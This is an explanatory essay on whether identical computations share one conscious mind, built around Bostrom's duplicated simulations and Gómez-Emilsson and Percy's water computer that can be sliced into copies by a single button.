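# Tiny reversible changes to a computation and the number of conscious minds

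## The question and the ideas it rests on

Computationalism about consciousness is the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind to exist, whatever the machine is made of. The view does not settle how many minds exist when two machines run the same computation at once. One possible answer is that there is one mind, because there is only one computation. But then altering one machine very slightly, so that the computations no longer match, should create a second mind, and undoing the alteration should make that mind vanish. *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) presents this difficulty as one branch of a larger puzzle about a water-driven computer that an operator can slice in half. The paper builds on questions about duplicated brains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in 2006.

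Two identical digital computers each run a detailed simulation of a woman and the room she sits in. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) is the source of this part of the thought experiment, and it includes the simulated surroundings so that both programs receive the same input. The machines are deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next, so two copies that start alike go through the same states in lockstep. A technician now flips one bit in the second machine from 0 to 1. The bit is part of the number that stores the brightness of a lamp in the simulated room, so for a minute the woman in the second simulation sees a slightly brighter lamp than the woman in the first. Then the technician puts everything back as it was. Did an additional mind exist for that minute and then cease to exist?

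If each machine has its own mind, there are two minds before, during and after the flip, so there is no change to explain. But if identical computations share a mind, the number of minds seems to go from one to two and back to one. It is hard to judge how serious a problem this is without first clarifying some terms, starting with "mind".

### Experience and computation

The minds in question are phenomenally conscious, which means that there is something it is like to be them, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put more weight on the first-person perspective, "some locus at which awareness can take place". Their emphasis suits a puzzle about number, because points of view seem to come in whole numbers, while it is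 unclear how one would count tastes and pains by themselves. A subject, or a mind, is a single conscious entity with its own point of view.

The idea that minds compute is older and broader than any claim about consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and describes it as the main paradigm in cognitive science today, but lists consciousness among the things critics think it cannot explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the classical form of the theory holds that processes such as reasoning and decision-making are literally computations, much like those of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules.

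Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that computation ever produces an experience, so the puzzle about the two machines requires a further assumption. Bostrom makes a fairly modest one, that a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences. This does not have to be a necessary truth for his purposes or for the puzzle.

Computationalism is appealing largely because it does not tie minds to a particular material. A description of a computation leaves out the physical details, so silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers could all carry out the same computation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used a related point to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. He thought a silicon-based Martian could be in the same mental state as a human, and that a theory tying the state to human neurophysiology rules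 this out for no good reason.

QRI's *Computation*, a wiki article from the Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, also presents an argument by small steps. It starts with an electronic computer running a program that we take to be conscious. An engineer spreads the computer's parts over many miles and slows it down until it needs years to solve an elementary problem. The abstract description of what it computes never changes, so a computationalist has no grounds for saying that consciousness faded along the way. Replacing electricity with water in the logic gates (the elementary switches that combine one or two bits into a new one) would then be a minor change, and the engineer could make it one gate at a time. The institute rejects the conclusion that the water computer would be conscious, since it denies that ordinary computation can support consciousness. It also points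 out that nobody has stated functionalism, the wider view that mental states are defined by the roles they play, precisely enough to make the inference certain.

Still, the argument shows where computationalism is open to challenge. If huge changes of material make no difference to a mind because they leave the computation unchanged, then changes to the computation are the ones that matter, and flipping a bit changes the computation.

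### What makes two computations the same

Much of this literature borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, in which an information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the hardware it runs on. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy illustrate the levels with multiplication. The first level is only that the system multiplies two numbers. The second is the method, such as Karatsuba's algorithm, and the way the numbers are written down. The third is the physical device, which might be a wooden computer driven by a hand-crank. The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. An earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished four, with separate levels for mechanisms and for the hardware that realizes them.

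Sorting illustrates the difference between the first two levels. Campero and colleagues note that a computer can sort a list by bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, or by merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the pieces and then combines them. Both methods produce the same sorted list, so two computers using them do the same thing at the first level but different things at the second. Computationalists disagree about which level matters for consciousness, but their theories generally leave out the third. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy criticize these theories, which specify a function or an algorithm and stay neutral about hardware.

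Some theories are hard to assign to a level. According to Integrated Information Theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system causally affect one another. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put the theory at the second level because they treat this causal structure as a restriction on the algorithm. Campero and colleagues put it at the third because two systems with the same function can have different physical connections and therefore, according to the theory, differ in consciousness.

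Marr's levels do not quite capture what the two machines in the example share. Two copies of one program working on different data follow the same algorithm but pass through different states. After the technician's flip, one digit differs, but both computers still run the same program by the same method. The puzzle arises only if "the same computation" means something closer to the same run, with the same program, starting state and input, and hence the same sequence of states. People can disagree about how closely the sequences must match, and a coarse enough comparison would ignore the lamp.

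Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out, and it has proved hard to define. If it required only that the system's successive states could be paired with those of the computation, then, as Putnam and others pointed out, a rock would implement almost any computation. The usual fix, which Campero and colleagues describe, is to add conditions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a system that once passed through states somebody can label 3, 3 and 9 implements multiplication only if other inputs would also have led to the right answers. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence.

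Even a device that meets this condition may be open to more than one interpretation. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the gate computes AND, which yields 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, which yields 1 when at least one input is 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term "semantic accounts" for views on which the content of a system's states determines which computation it performs. On mechanistic accounts, the organization of the system's working parts determines this instead. The two computers in the example are physically alike and somebody uses them in the same way, so if the first runs the simulation, the second does too, whichever account is right.

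### Types, tokens and two kinds of sameness

The terms for counting the runs come from the study of words. Charles Sanders Peirce observed in 1906 that a printed page usually contains about twenty instances of "the", although English has only one such word. The word itself is a type, and each printed instance is a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two types and four tokens.

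Counted the same way, the two machines before the flip contain one computation-type and two tokens of it. The disagreement is over which of these numbers matches the number of experiences. On the type reading, which Bostrom calls Unification, identical computations share one experience however many machines run them. Bostrom defends the token reading, which he calls Duplication, in which each run has its own experience. With words, both counts are correct, since "word" is ambiguous. Bostrom rejects the same answer for "mind" because the number of experiences seems to matter for practical reasons: if someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, either there is more pain in the world afterwards or there is not.

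A related distinction is between two meanings of "same", qualitative identity and numerical identity. Two billiard balls from one mould are qualitatively identical, or nearly so, because they share their properties, but they are numerically distinct because there are two of them. Philosophers have long argued over whether two things could be exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity mentions Max Black's well-known test case of a universe containing only two indistinguishable spheres. On the token reading, the two women have qualitatively identical but numerically distinct experiences, whereas on the type reading there is numerically one experience with two machines underlying it.

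The type reading makes the number of minds depend on how alike two computations are. Much of the difficulty arises because qualitative likeness comes in degrees, while numerical identity, at least on the ordinary view, does not. Two machines can differ slightly, but it is hard to see how there could be slightly more than one subject, although Bostrom argues that in certain cases the amount of experience can be fractional.

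### What "infinitesimal" and "reversible" mean here

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy write of an "infinitesimal change" that creates a new consciousness and of a "trivially reversible step". Both expressions can mislead. "Infinitesimal" here describes a change that one can make as small as one likes. In mathematics, it means, roughly, a quantity that is not zero but is closer to zero than any ordinary nonzero number. Whether a change can be made as small as one likes depends on the kind of machine.

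An analog machine represents information with a continuously variable quantity. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a version of their water computer in which that quantity is the volume of flow. Two flows can differ by any amount, however small. A digital machine uses strings of separate symbols instead, so two memories of *n* bits that differ at all must differ by at least one bit. In a one-gigabyte memory, which holds eight billion bits, the smallest possible change is one bit in eight billion.

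The voltages inside a digital computer vary continuously, but its designers ensure that small variations do not matter, so a slightly weak signal still counts as a 1. A minute disturbance to the hardware can therefore leave the computation exactly as it was, and any disturbance that does change the computation changes at least one whole bit. So a defender of the type reading can at least point to a definite first difference between two digital runs, which is not possible for analog runs. The size of a flip is a poor guide to the size of its effects, since one wrong bit can send a program down an entirely different path.

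"Reversible" is not meant here in its technical computer science sense. A computation is logically reversible if each of its states could have come from only one previous state, so it could be run backwards. Most computations are not logically reversible. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the inputs can't be recovered from the output. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that general-purpose machines, which ordinarily aren't logically reversible, can be redesigned so that every step is. This result interests mainly physicists, because it suggests that computers could run while giving off very little heat.

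In the puzzle, a change is reversible if somebody can undo it, and the computer can be an ordinary one. Flipping the altered bit back at the end of the minute may not restore the whole machine, because by then the program has read the altered brightness and the difference has spread into the simulated woman's brain. But the technician can copy over the memory of the first computer, which was never altered. This puts the two machines in the same state, and because both are deterministic, their states stay identical from then on. The two runs still differed for one minute, and if a second mind existed during that minute, copying the memory doesn't change the fact that it did.

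### Counting minds at a moment

The puzzle of the two machines is about how many subjects of experience there are at any one time. Whether the technician killed someone is a question about survival, which philosophers usually treat as a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes the population question, how many people there are at a given time, from the persistence question, which of the people who exist at one time still exist later.

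Bostrom counts experiences rather than persons, because one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might literally share one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy count conscious entities, but they too set aside the question of survival. They note that empty individualism, the view that no subject lasts beyond a moment, does not solve the counting problem, because even a pattern that exists only for a moment involves some number of points of view.

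Suppose the technician comes back the next day and brightens the lamp again. Someone who accepts the type reading may wonder whether yesterday's second mind has returned or a new one has taken its place. Theories of personal identity differ on such cases, but either way there are two minds while the lamp is brighter.

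## The computer that can be cut in half and the argument drawn from it

The two machines in the lamp example were separate from the start, and it would not be very surprising if twice as much machinery supported twice as many minds. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make this point about copying a person's whole body and brain. The copy doubles the mass in the system, so they see nothing troubling in two consciousnesses resulting. They wanted a case in which one computer becomes two while the amount of matter stays the same. Their computer runs on water because a thin sheet can divide one stream into two, and they describe it gate by gate to show that someone could cut it without taking it apart.

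### Gates, memory and a clock

A stream of water in a pipe represents 1, and an empty pipe represents 0. Each gate has two input pipes, an output pipe and a drain. In the AND gate, if both inputs are on, the streams collide and the water gathers in a cup around the mouth of the output pipe, then flows out through that pipe, so the output is 1. A single stream shoots past the cup into the drain, so the output is 0. Two merged streams contain twice as much water as one, so a further mechanism siphons off the excess before the water reaches the next gate.

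The XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. It has the same design, but with the drain and the output pipe swapped. Colliding streams go down the drain, while a single stream flies past the drain and out through the output pipe.

These two gates are enough to make a third, called NAND (for "not AND"), whose output is 1 unless both inputs are 1. For inputs *a* and *b*, the recipe is:

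NAND(*a*, *b*) = XOR(1, AND(*a*, *b*))

The 1 in the formula is a stream that is always on.

| *a* | *b* | AND(*a*, *b*) | NAND(*a*, *b*) = XOR(1, AND(*a*, *b*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top three rows, nothing comes out of the AND gate, so the permanent stream crosses the XOR gate undisturbed and the output is 1. In the bottom row, the AND gate releases a stream that hits the permanent one, and both flow into the drain, so the output is 0.

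NAND is a universal gate, so a large enough network of NAND gates can compute any function from bits to bits. For example, if the same stream feeds both inputs, the gate computes NOT, because NAND(*a*, *a*) is 1 exactly when *a* is 0. Two NAND gates can store a bit if each feeds its output into the other. With enough gates and stored bits, the water computer can do whatever a Turing machine can, except that its memory is finite.

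Streams collide only if they reach a gate together, so the machine also needs a clock. The Christian Science Monitor's *How engineers built the world's first water computer* describes one that Manu Prakash and two graduate students at Stanford University made from tiny water droplets, which they trapped and moved with a magnetic field. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine a cruder clock, in which a motor opens and closes a valve at a fixed frequency to release water from a giant swimming pool. As an alternative that needs no electricity, they suggest a Pythagorean cup, which has a hidden siphon that empties it whenever the water reaches a certain height. If a constant trickle fills the cup, the water leaves in regular bursts.

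Engineers have built most of these parts. According to *The dry history of liquid computers* (Adamatzky, 2018), the fluid devices of the 1960s included AND, NOT, OR and XOR elements, counters and shift registers, and people used them to control missiles and machine tools. One of the best-known gates had two nozzles at right angles. If both were on, their jets merged and entered a central outlet, but a single jet went into a vent. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite a more recent machine that Paulo Blikstein made as a student at the MIT Media Lab. HotHardware's *Programmable Water* reports that this machine could perform AND and XOR, and that Blikstein later extended it into a four-bit adder made of acrylic and rubber tubing.

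Morgan, Barrow and colleagues (2016), in *Simple fluidic digital half-adder*, performed both operations with a single junction of five channels, less than a millimetre deep, in a plastic disc. One output channel gives the XOR of the two inputs, another gives the AND, and the fifth channel is a drain. The junction worked at all three combinations of oil and water flow that they tried. They only simulated chaining such junctions into a full adder, and their device needed outside pumps to move the liquid.

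An adder is far simpler than a mind. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy admit that a machine made only of NAND water gates would be extremely large for most calculations of interest, would probably malfunction often, and would need a lot of error correction. They also assume frictionless pipes and extra motors to boost the flow. The machine's impracticality matters little for their purposes, because the theories they criticize are about what would be conscious if it existed, and set no limit on size or speed.

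### Which theories are in scope

According to some theories, running a certain computation C is enough for a system to be in a conscious state S. The water computer can run C, so these theories imply that it would be in S if it did. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy target a wide range of theories, including global workspace theory, higher-order theories, and theories that model the mind on neural networks. Global workspace theory is roughly the view that information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it.

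Campero and colleagues explain that, according to Integrated Information Theory, a system that exists only as a program on a serial processor does not have the consciousness it would have if somebody built it physically. So programming a general-purpose water computer would not be enough. One would have to arrange the gates themselves in the right causal pattern. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention a two-dimensional grid of XOR gates as an arrangement that may have some consciousness according to the theory.

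The thought experiment does not apply to theories that require a particular material or physical mechanism, such as neurons or a certain kind of field. For instance, water gates could reproduce the inputs and outputs of a quantum circuit but not the way the circuit works, so the thought experiment does not apply to a theory that ties consciousness to the quantum mechanism. It does apply to theories that require analog computation, because the water computer has an analog version.

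### The sheet and the button

Every gate of the water computer would fit in a flat drawing. The real pipes also have depth, but the computation doesn't depend on it. In an AND gate, the front half of the water collides and drains just as the back half does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe the gates as redundant in this direction, and they divide the water along it, separating front from back.

The builders cut a thin slit at the edge of each pipe and gate, and another down the middle of the swimming pool, and put a thin, rigid sheet into each slit. At first the sheets only plug the slits. When a sheet slides into a pipe, it splits the stream lengthwise, without blocking the flow, into a front stream and a back stream that run side by side in the same direction. A single button labelled "slice/unslice" controls all the sheets. Pressing it once turns the original system P into two systems,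 A and B, each of which performs C. Pressing it again withdraws the sheets and merges the streams.

The cut doesn't change the computation. A pipe with water in it represents a 1, and after the cut the front and back of that pipe both still contain water, so each represents a 1 and no gate changes its output. The analog version is less straightforward, because if the volume of flow represents a number, halving the volume would halve the number, unless we read each flow in proportion to the size of its channel.

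Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine adding food colouring to one side to show that A and B are separate. The colouring spreads through that half of the computer and leaves the water in the other half clear. They also describe an AND gate with green water entering the front through one input and blue water entering the back through both. The green stream runs into the drain, so the output at the front is 0. The blue streams collide, so the output at the back is 1. This is stronger evidence than the colouring alone because the two halves of one gate can do different calculations at the same time.

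The halves might still disturb each other slightly through the sheet, but a digital machine tolerates small disturbances. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that two well-shielded computers in one room have no "functionally relevant" causal connection, even though they have slight electromagnetic effects on each other. The same seems true of A and B.

The idea of dividing a computer lengthwise is older than the water computer. Campero and colleagues trace it to Bostrom and describe a version in which someone gradually inserts an insulator into all the copper wires of an electronic machine. The water version has the advantage that one simple mechanism cuts all the pipes, the gates and the clock. In thought experiments about dividing or fusing brains, a critic can always suspect that the experience changed during the long, complicated surgery. Sliding in a sheet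 leaves much less room for that suspicion. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy grant that the mechanism must already be in place, which makes the computer larger than one without it, but pressing the button adds nothing further.

### One subject or two

On the token reading, there are two subjects after the cut. The operator can cut each half again to get four subjects, then eight, and so on until the channels are too narrow for water to flow properly. When the sheets withdraw, all the subjects become one again. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit, which they define as an operation that increases the number of identical conscious entities in a physical system without materially changing its mass, and that relies only on a conceptually simple manipulation of what is already there.

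They think that Integrated Information Theory leads naturally to this result. After the cut there are two separate sets of causal connections, each with the same amount of consciousness (Φ) as the original.

A token theorist might wonder whether the cut adds anything. Campero and colleagues suggest in a footnote about the electronic version that if the computer already goes through the right states, then so does the top half of its material, and two experiences may not require the insulator. In that case the button would create nobody, but it would be hard to say how many minds an ordinary computer contains, since its material can be divided in many ways. One possible reply is that the front half of the water could not behave independently before the cut, because if someone had stopped the front stream, water from the back would have spilled into its place. This reply makes the number of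 minds depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, which not everyone accepts.

On the type reading, there is still one subject after the cut, because A and B are running the same computation. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that further machinery could move A and B as far apart as we like while they continue to compute in step, so the type theorist can't appeal to their closeness and has to rely entirely on the computations being the same. This becomes a problem once the computations start to differ.

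Suppose that B gradually comes to differ from A, until B is simulating somebody else in another room. There are then two subjects, and the type theorist has to explain how the second one came about. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compare this with the sorites paradox, in which someone adds grains of sand one at a time and it is unclear when there is a heap. They argue that every version of the type reading must accept at least one of three options:

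- **Any difference:** even an infinitesimal change to B creates a second subject.
- **By degrees:** as B changes, it contributes a growing fraction of a second experience, and at no point does the number of subjects jump.
- **Past a threshold:** small changes to B make no difference to the number of subjects, but there is an amount of difference at which a second subject appears.

The "by degrees" option avoids jumps, but it is unclear what a fraction of an experience would be, or whether A or B would contribute it. The threshold option permits exploits for much the same reason as the first option. The operator could bring B to just below the threshold and then make one small change to push it across. In a digital computer, "any difference" is itself a threshold option, with the threshold at one bit.

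### The argument from any difference, premise by premise

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present the difficulty with the first option in only a few sentences. The computation in B changes from C to C′, a slightly different one. If we fill in the steps, the argument has five premises:

1. All runs of one type of computation share a single subject.
2. C and C′ are different types of computation.
3. Different types of computation give rise to different experiences, S and S′.
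4. Different experiences at the same time need different subjects.
5. A trivial, reversible step should not create a rich mind.

"Experience" here must mean everything a subject experiences at a moment. Otherwise premise 4 would be false of anyone who tastes chocolate while listening to music. According to premise 1, A and B share one subject before the change. According to premises 2, 3 and 4, there are two subjects afterwards. The second subject's experience is no less rich than the first's, since she experiences an entire room, yet only a small, easily reversible change brought her into existence. This conflicts with premise 5, so at least one of the premises is false.

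On a stronger reading of premise 1, there is exactly one subject for each type of computation. Premises 3 and 4 would then be unnecessary, because two types would directly imply two subjects. The weaker reading is more useful, since a type theorist can accept that identical computations share a subject without being sure that different computations never do.

One response is to deny that identical runs share a subject, which means giving up the type reading. A and B then each had a subject from the moment the sheet came down, and the change to B adds nobody. But pressing the button now creates a mind. A token theorist can say that this is less strange than the change to B creating one, because the sheet turns one causally connected machine into two independent ones, whereas the change to B affects a few pipes in a machine that was already separate. But if all such exploits are unacceptable,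 the token reading is no improvement.

A type theorist can deny that C and C′ are different types, because not every difference in detail has to count as a difference in the computation. *On building Omelas for shrimp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, gives the example of two simulations of a person that add the same two numbers in opposite orders. The post, which presents the type reading sympathetically, describes it as odd that this difference alone should make them entirely different people.

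Some small differences have to matter, even if the order of addition plausibly doesn't. Suppose the brightness of the simulated lamp is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the operator raises it by 1 at a time. If none of these increases changes the type of computation, the simulation of a dark room is the same type as the simulation of a brightly lit one, which defeats the purpose of distinguishing types. If one of them does change the type, the same argument applies to that increase. Counting computations more coarsely therefore reduces the number of small changes that create a mind, but doesn't eliminate them. It also requires the type theorist to say how coarse the count should be and why.

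Computationalism does not imply that each computation has its own experience, so a computationalist can hold that two different computations give the same one. They can agree that adding numbers in the opposite order makes a different computation but insist that nobody could feel the difference.

This makes premise 3 doubtful as a general claim, but the argument needs only one small change that does affect the experience. The operator can choose that change, such as one that makes a lamp look just noticeably brighter. To block the argument here, the type theorist would have to say that no small change to a computation ever affects experience, which is hard to believe given how many small changes in experience we seem to have. If C and C′ are different types of computation with the same experience, the type theorist also has to decide whether to count subjects by type of computation or by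 type of experience. Only the second choice keeps the number of subjects at one.

One could deny that different experiences need different subjects and say that a single subject has both S and S′. This keeps the number of subjects the same, but it is hard to imagine what her life would be like. She would see the lamp at two brightnesses, yet nothing in A or B could combine the two views or remark on the difference, because neither half receives any information from the other. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy appeal to the fact that normal waking consciousness seems unified and bounded. They ask whether a small change to the visual part of the computation would give the original subject additional visual experiences, and how such a subject could later become two.

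If one subject can have experiences in two disconnected machines, it is unclear why she should not also have the experiences in every other machine and brain. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to open individualism, the view that there is only one subject in the universe. That view solves the problem, but few people would accept it just to solve a problem about a water computer. It also won't satisfy those who count experiences instead of subjects, because there is one total experience before the change and there are two after it, whoever has them.

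One response is to accept that trivial, reversible steps can create rich minds. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this biting the bullet, and they do not claim that it is incoherent. It may be easier to accept than it sounds, because the trivial last step comes after someone has built a gigantic computer, programmed a mind into it and fitted it with a slicing mechanism. As they mention in connection with ethics, general anaesthesia and deep sleep are also reversible and easy to describe as pressing a button, even if the mechanisms are complicated. We do not usually object to a theory of consciousness because it implies that a small dose of a drug can switch a mind off.

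A type theorist can also point out that B was already running an entire simulation before anyone changed it. If an editor changes one letter in one of two identical copies of a novel, there are two texts instead of one. This is unremarkable because all the other words were already on the page. Likewise, the change to B only made an existing run of the computation behind a mind count separately, rather than producing that computation from nothing.

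The comparison eases the feeling that something has come from nothing, but it makes little difference whether we count one text or two. If the second subject is in pain, however, then according to the type theorist the change to B has brought into existence someone who is suffering. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that computationalists who accept such implications have a duty to respond to them, but they do not claim that the response must fail. Some theorists also object to the sudden jump in the number of subjects, whatever its ethical consequences.

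### Eight slices and eight labels

The change could produce more than one extra mind. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that the operator could slice the computer many times and perturb each slice differently.

Three rounds of cutting turn one computer into two, then four, then eight. Each slice has three bits of memory set aside for a label, which starts as 000 in every slice. Three bits have 2³ = 8 possible values, so the operator can give each slice a different label, from 000 to 111. We assume the label sets the brightness of the lamp in the simulated room, so that it affects the experience. If the program never used the label, we would first have to ask whether unused bits can matter to a mind.

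| Stage | Subjects on the type reading | Subjects on the token reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 1 | 1 |
| Eight slices, all labelled 000 | 1 | 8 |
| Eight slices, labelled 000 to 111 | 8 | 8 |
| Labels erased | 1 | 8 |
| Sheets withdrawn | 1 | 1 |

The operator needs to change only twelve bits to write all the labels. One slice keeps 000, three slices need one bit changed, three need two, and one needs all three. If the operator labels the slices one at a time, the type count rises gradually from 1 to 8, since each newly labelled slice leaves the group that still shares a subject. Label length grows much more slowly than the number of slices. Ten-bit labels would distinguish 1,024 slices and so create as many subjects on the type reading, provided the channels could be that narrow.

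To erase the labels, the operator copies the state of the unaltered slice into the other seven, just as the technician restored the second machine. The type count then falls back to 1. The operator should do this before withdrawing the sheets, because if the labels still differed, some pipes would have water in only some slices. The merged gates would then receive a partial stream, which is neither a clear 1 nor a clear 0.

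The two readings disagree about when the minds appear. The token count goes from one to eight when the sheets move, and labelling the slices doesn't change it. The type count changes only with the labels. Once the slices have different labels, there are eight subjects on either reading, in a machine that had one before the operator began, though the amount of water has hardly changed. Adopting the type reading to rule out this outcome therefore only adds a step before it occurs.

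The 8 in the token column is right only if each slice counts once and nothing else counts. Pruss argues that functionalists are not entitled to assume this. On the standard view, as he presents it, a mind is a system of "black boxes" with inputs, outputs and internal states, and any system with the same organization is also a mind, whatever is inside the boxes. If two duplicates run in step, each pair of corresponding boxes can be treated as one larger box, and the system of larger boxes has the same organization as each duplicate. It should therefore be a third mind, although it seems obvious that there are only two. Pruss thinks this is absurd and that we should abandon standard functionalism.

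If his argument works for two duplicates, it should work for any group of slices. Eight slices form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 groups, counting the single slices, so there would be 255 minds while all the labels are 000. In Pruss's construction, a combined box is broken as soon as its parts are in different states, and a system with a broken box is dead. Writing the eight labels would therefore leave only the eight single slices alive. On the token reading, this perturbation would reduce the number of minds by 247. Erasing the labels would not revive the lost minds, because Pruss stipulates that a system stays dead once any of its boxes has broken.

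The natural objection is that eight causally separate slices are not a single system. Pruss replies that a functionalist isn't supposed to care how a box is put together, and that each part matters to the combined box because the box would break if one part changed without the other. This seems to rely heavily on an artificial definition of "broken", which Pruss defends by noting that a thing can be broken without being in pieces. In any case, a token theorist who wants the answer to be 8 needs a principle that excludes groups of slices, and the fact that food colouring does not spread between slices does not provide one by itself.

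### A mind that is almost identical

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy define an exploit as an operation that adds identical conscious entities, but their use of the term here does not match that definition. Changing B adds a subject who is slightly different from the first. On the type reading, identical computations share one subject, so no operation could add identical subjects. Taken literally, the definition therefore guarantees that the type reading is free of exploits. They nevertheless call the change to B an exploit "as defined above", and then describe only "a new entity with a potentially rich phenomenology", without requiring that it be identical to anything.

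The definition could drop the word "identical" with little harm, because the reasons for disliking exploits mostly don't depend on it. One reason is the intuition that rich experiences should not be so easy to create and destroy. Another is the idea of a conservation principle, that the total volume of experience is somehow connected to the amount of physical material that supports it. A second woman who sees the lamp slightly brighter conflicts with both about as much as an exact duplicate would. She still experiences the rest of the room, her body and her thoughts, and the machine contains no more water than before.

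In the original case, if the subjects after the cut are identical to the subject before it, the cut can't merely have divided one experience into two lesser ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy contrast this with thought experiments about dividing a brain, where each half has less mass and fewer mechanisms and might have less of an experience. A slightly brighter lamp doesn't make an experience poorer, so the perturbed machine's experience isn't divided into lesser ones either. The charge against the type reading therefore still stands, at least if we measure what has happened by counting subjects.

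A type theorist could measure the amount of experience differently. She already believes that repeating an experience exactly adds nothing to the world, so she could naturally add that repeating it almost exactly adds almost nothing. Only a slight difference in brightness is new, since the rest of the room was there before. The small physical change would then have a correspondingly small effect on the total amount of experience, leaving nothing to exploit. *On building Omelas for shrimp* takes a position of this kind about ethics, treating the uniqueness of a simulation as a matter of degree. But if the second subject adds almost nothing, it is hard to maintain that the change created a whole new subject. This reply moves the type theorist from the "any difference" option to "by degrees", and she then has to explain how there could be a small fraction of a second subject.

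## Whether two identical computations have one experience or two

On the type reading, all runs of one computation share a single subject. Bostrom rejects this reading because of what it implies about which acts cause pain and what people can learn from observation.

### Bostrom's case for two experiences

On the type reading, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world. Neither does forcing a contented brain into exactly the state of a suffering brain that already exists elsewhere. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture should be any less wrong because a copy of the victim's resulting brain state exists somewhere. His point concerns only reasons based on pleasure and pain, so a type theorist could still object to the torture on other grounds, such as the victim's lack of consent.

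Cosmological data suggest that the universe is quite likely infinite, with infinitely many galaxies and planets. Random local processes have some chance, however small, of producing a human brain in any possible state, so in an infinite universe every such state exists somewhere with probability one. On the type reading, which says that identical computations have only one experience, every possible human experience then exists whatever we do, and nobody can add a pain to the world or prevent one. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are.

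A type theorist may reply that perhaps we make no difference, and that wishing we did is not evidence that we do. The token reading also helps less here than it first appears to. It implies that a torturer causes a particular pain that would not otherwise have existed, which the type reading denies. But if infinitely many people already have exactly the same kind of pain, one more does not change the total.

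The argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 even if the true figure is 2.7, because their instruments fail or they hallucinate. Such observers are rare, so we can normally ignore them. If the true figure were 3.1, almost everybody would read 3.1, so our reading of 2.7 is good evidence for 2.7.

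On the type reading, the mistaken experiences are not rare. An experience counts once no matter how many astronomers have it, and there are presumably as many detailed ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 as of 2.7. Each of them occurs exactly once, whatever the temperature is. Bostrom adds that even if there were more ways of experiencing 2.7, we could not infer the true temperature from their number, because it would be the same if the true temperature were 3.1.

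A type theorist who accepts this result needs some other account of why observations are evidence, because the case for an infinite universe itself rests on astronomers' observations. Bostrom allows that such an account might exist but expects it to be less natural than counting each observer's experience separately.

### Distant copies and the end of a coincidence

Bostrom also appeals more directly to intuition. If the type reading is true, he writes, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first happens to enter a state that no other brain is in at any place or time. It might stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that another brain has already been through, perhaps millions of years ago in another galaxy. It seems odd that whether your brain produces experience should depend on events with no causal connection to it.

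This description is stronger than the type reading requires. A type theorist can say that your brain is enough for an experience at every moment, and that at some moments another brain happens to be enough for the same experience. Then no experience stops at 10:34. But whether pricking your finger adds a pain to the world still depends on what is happening in other galaxies, which you have no way of finding out.

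The count in the lamp example also depends on what is running elsewhere. Suppose a third machine, in a distant galaxy, has been running the version with the brighter lamp all along. On the type reading, there were already two minds before the technician flipped the bit. After the flip, the second machine shares a mind with the third instead of the first, and there are still two minds. In an infinite universe such a machine almost certainly exists, so no flip adds a mind. The type reading then avoids the original objection completely, but only because it implies that nothing, including having a child, can add a mind.

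If there is no third machine, the flip does add a mind. But the second machine would have had a mind of its own all along if the first had not existed, as Bostrom stipulates of his two brains. It lacked one only because the first machine happened to be running exactly the same computation, and the flip made the two computations differ.

The technician could have ended the sharing by changing only the first machine. Flipping the bit there would also have produced two minds, and switching that machine off would have left the second with a mind it no longer shared.

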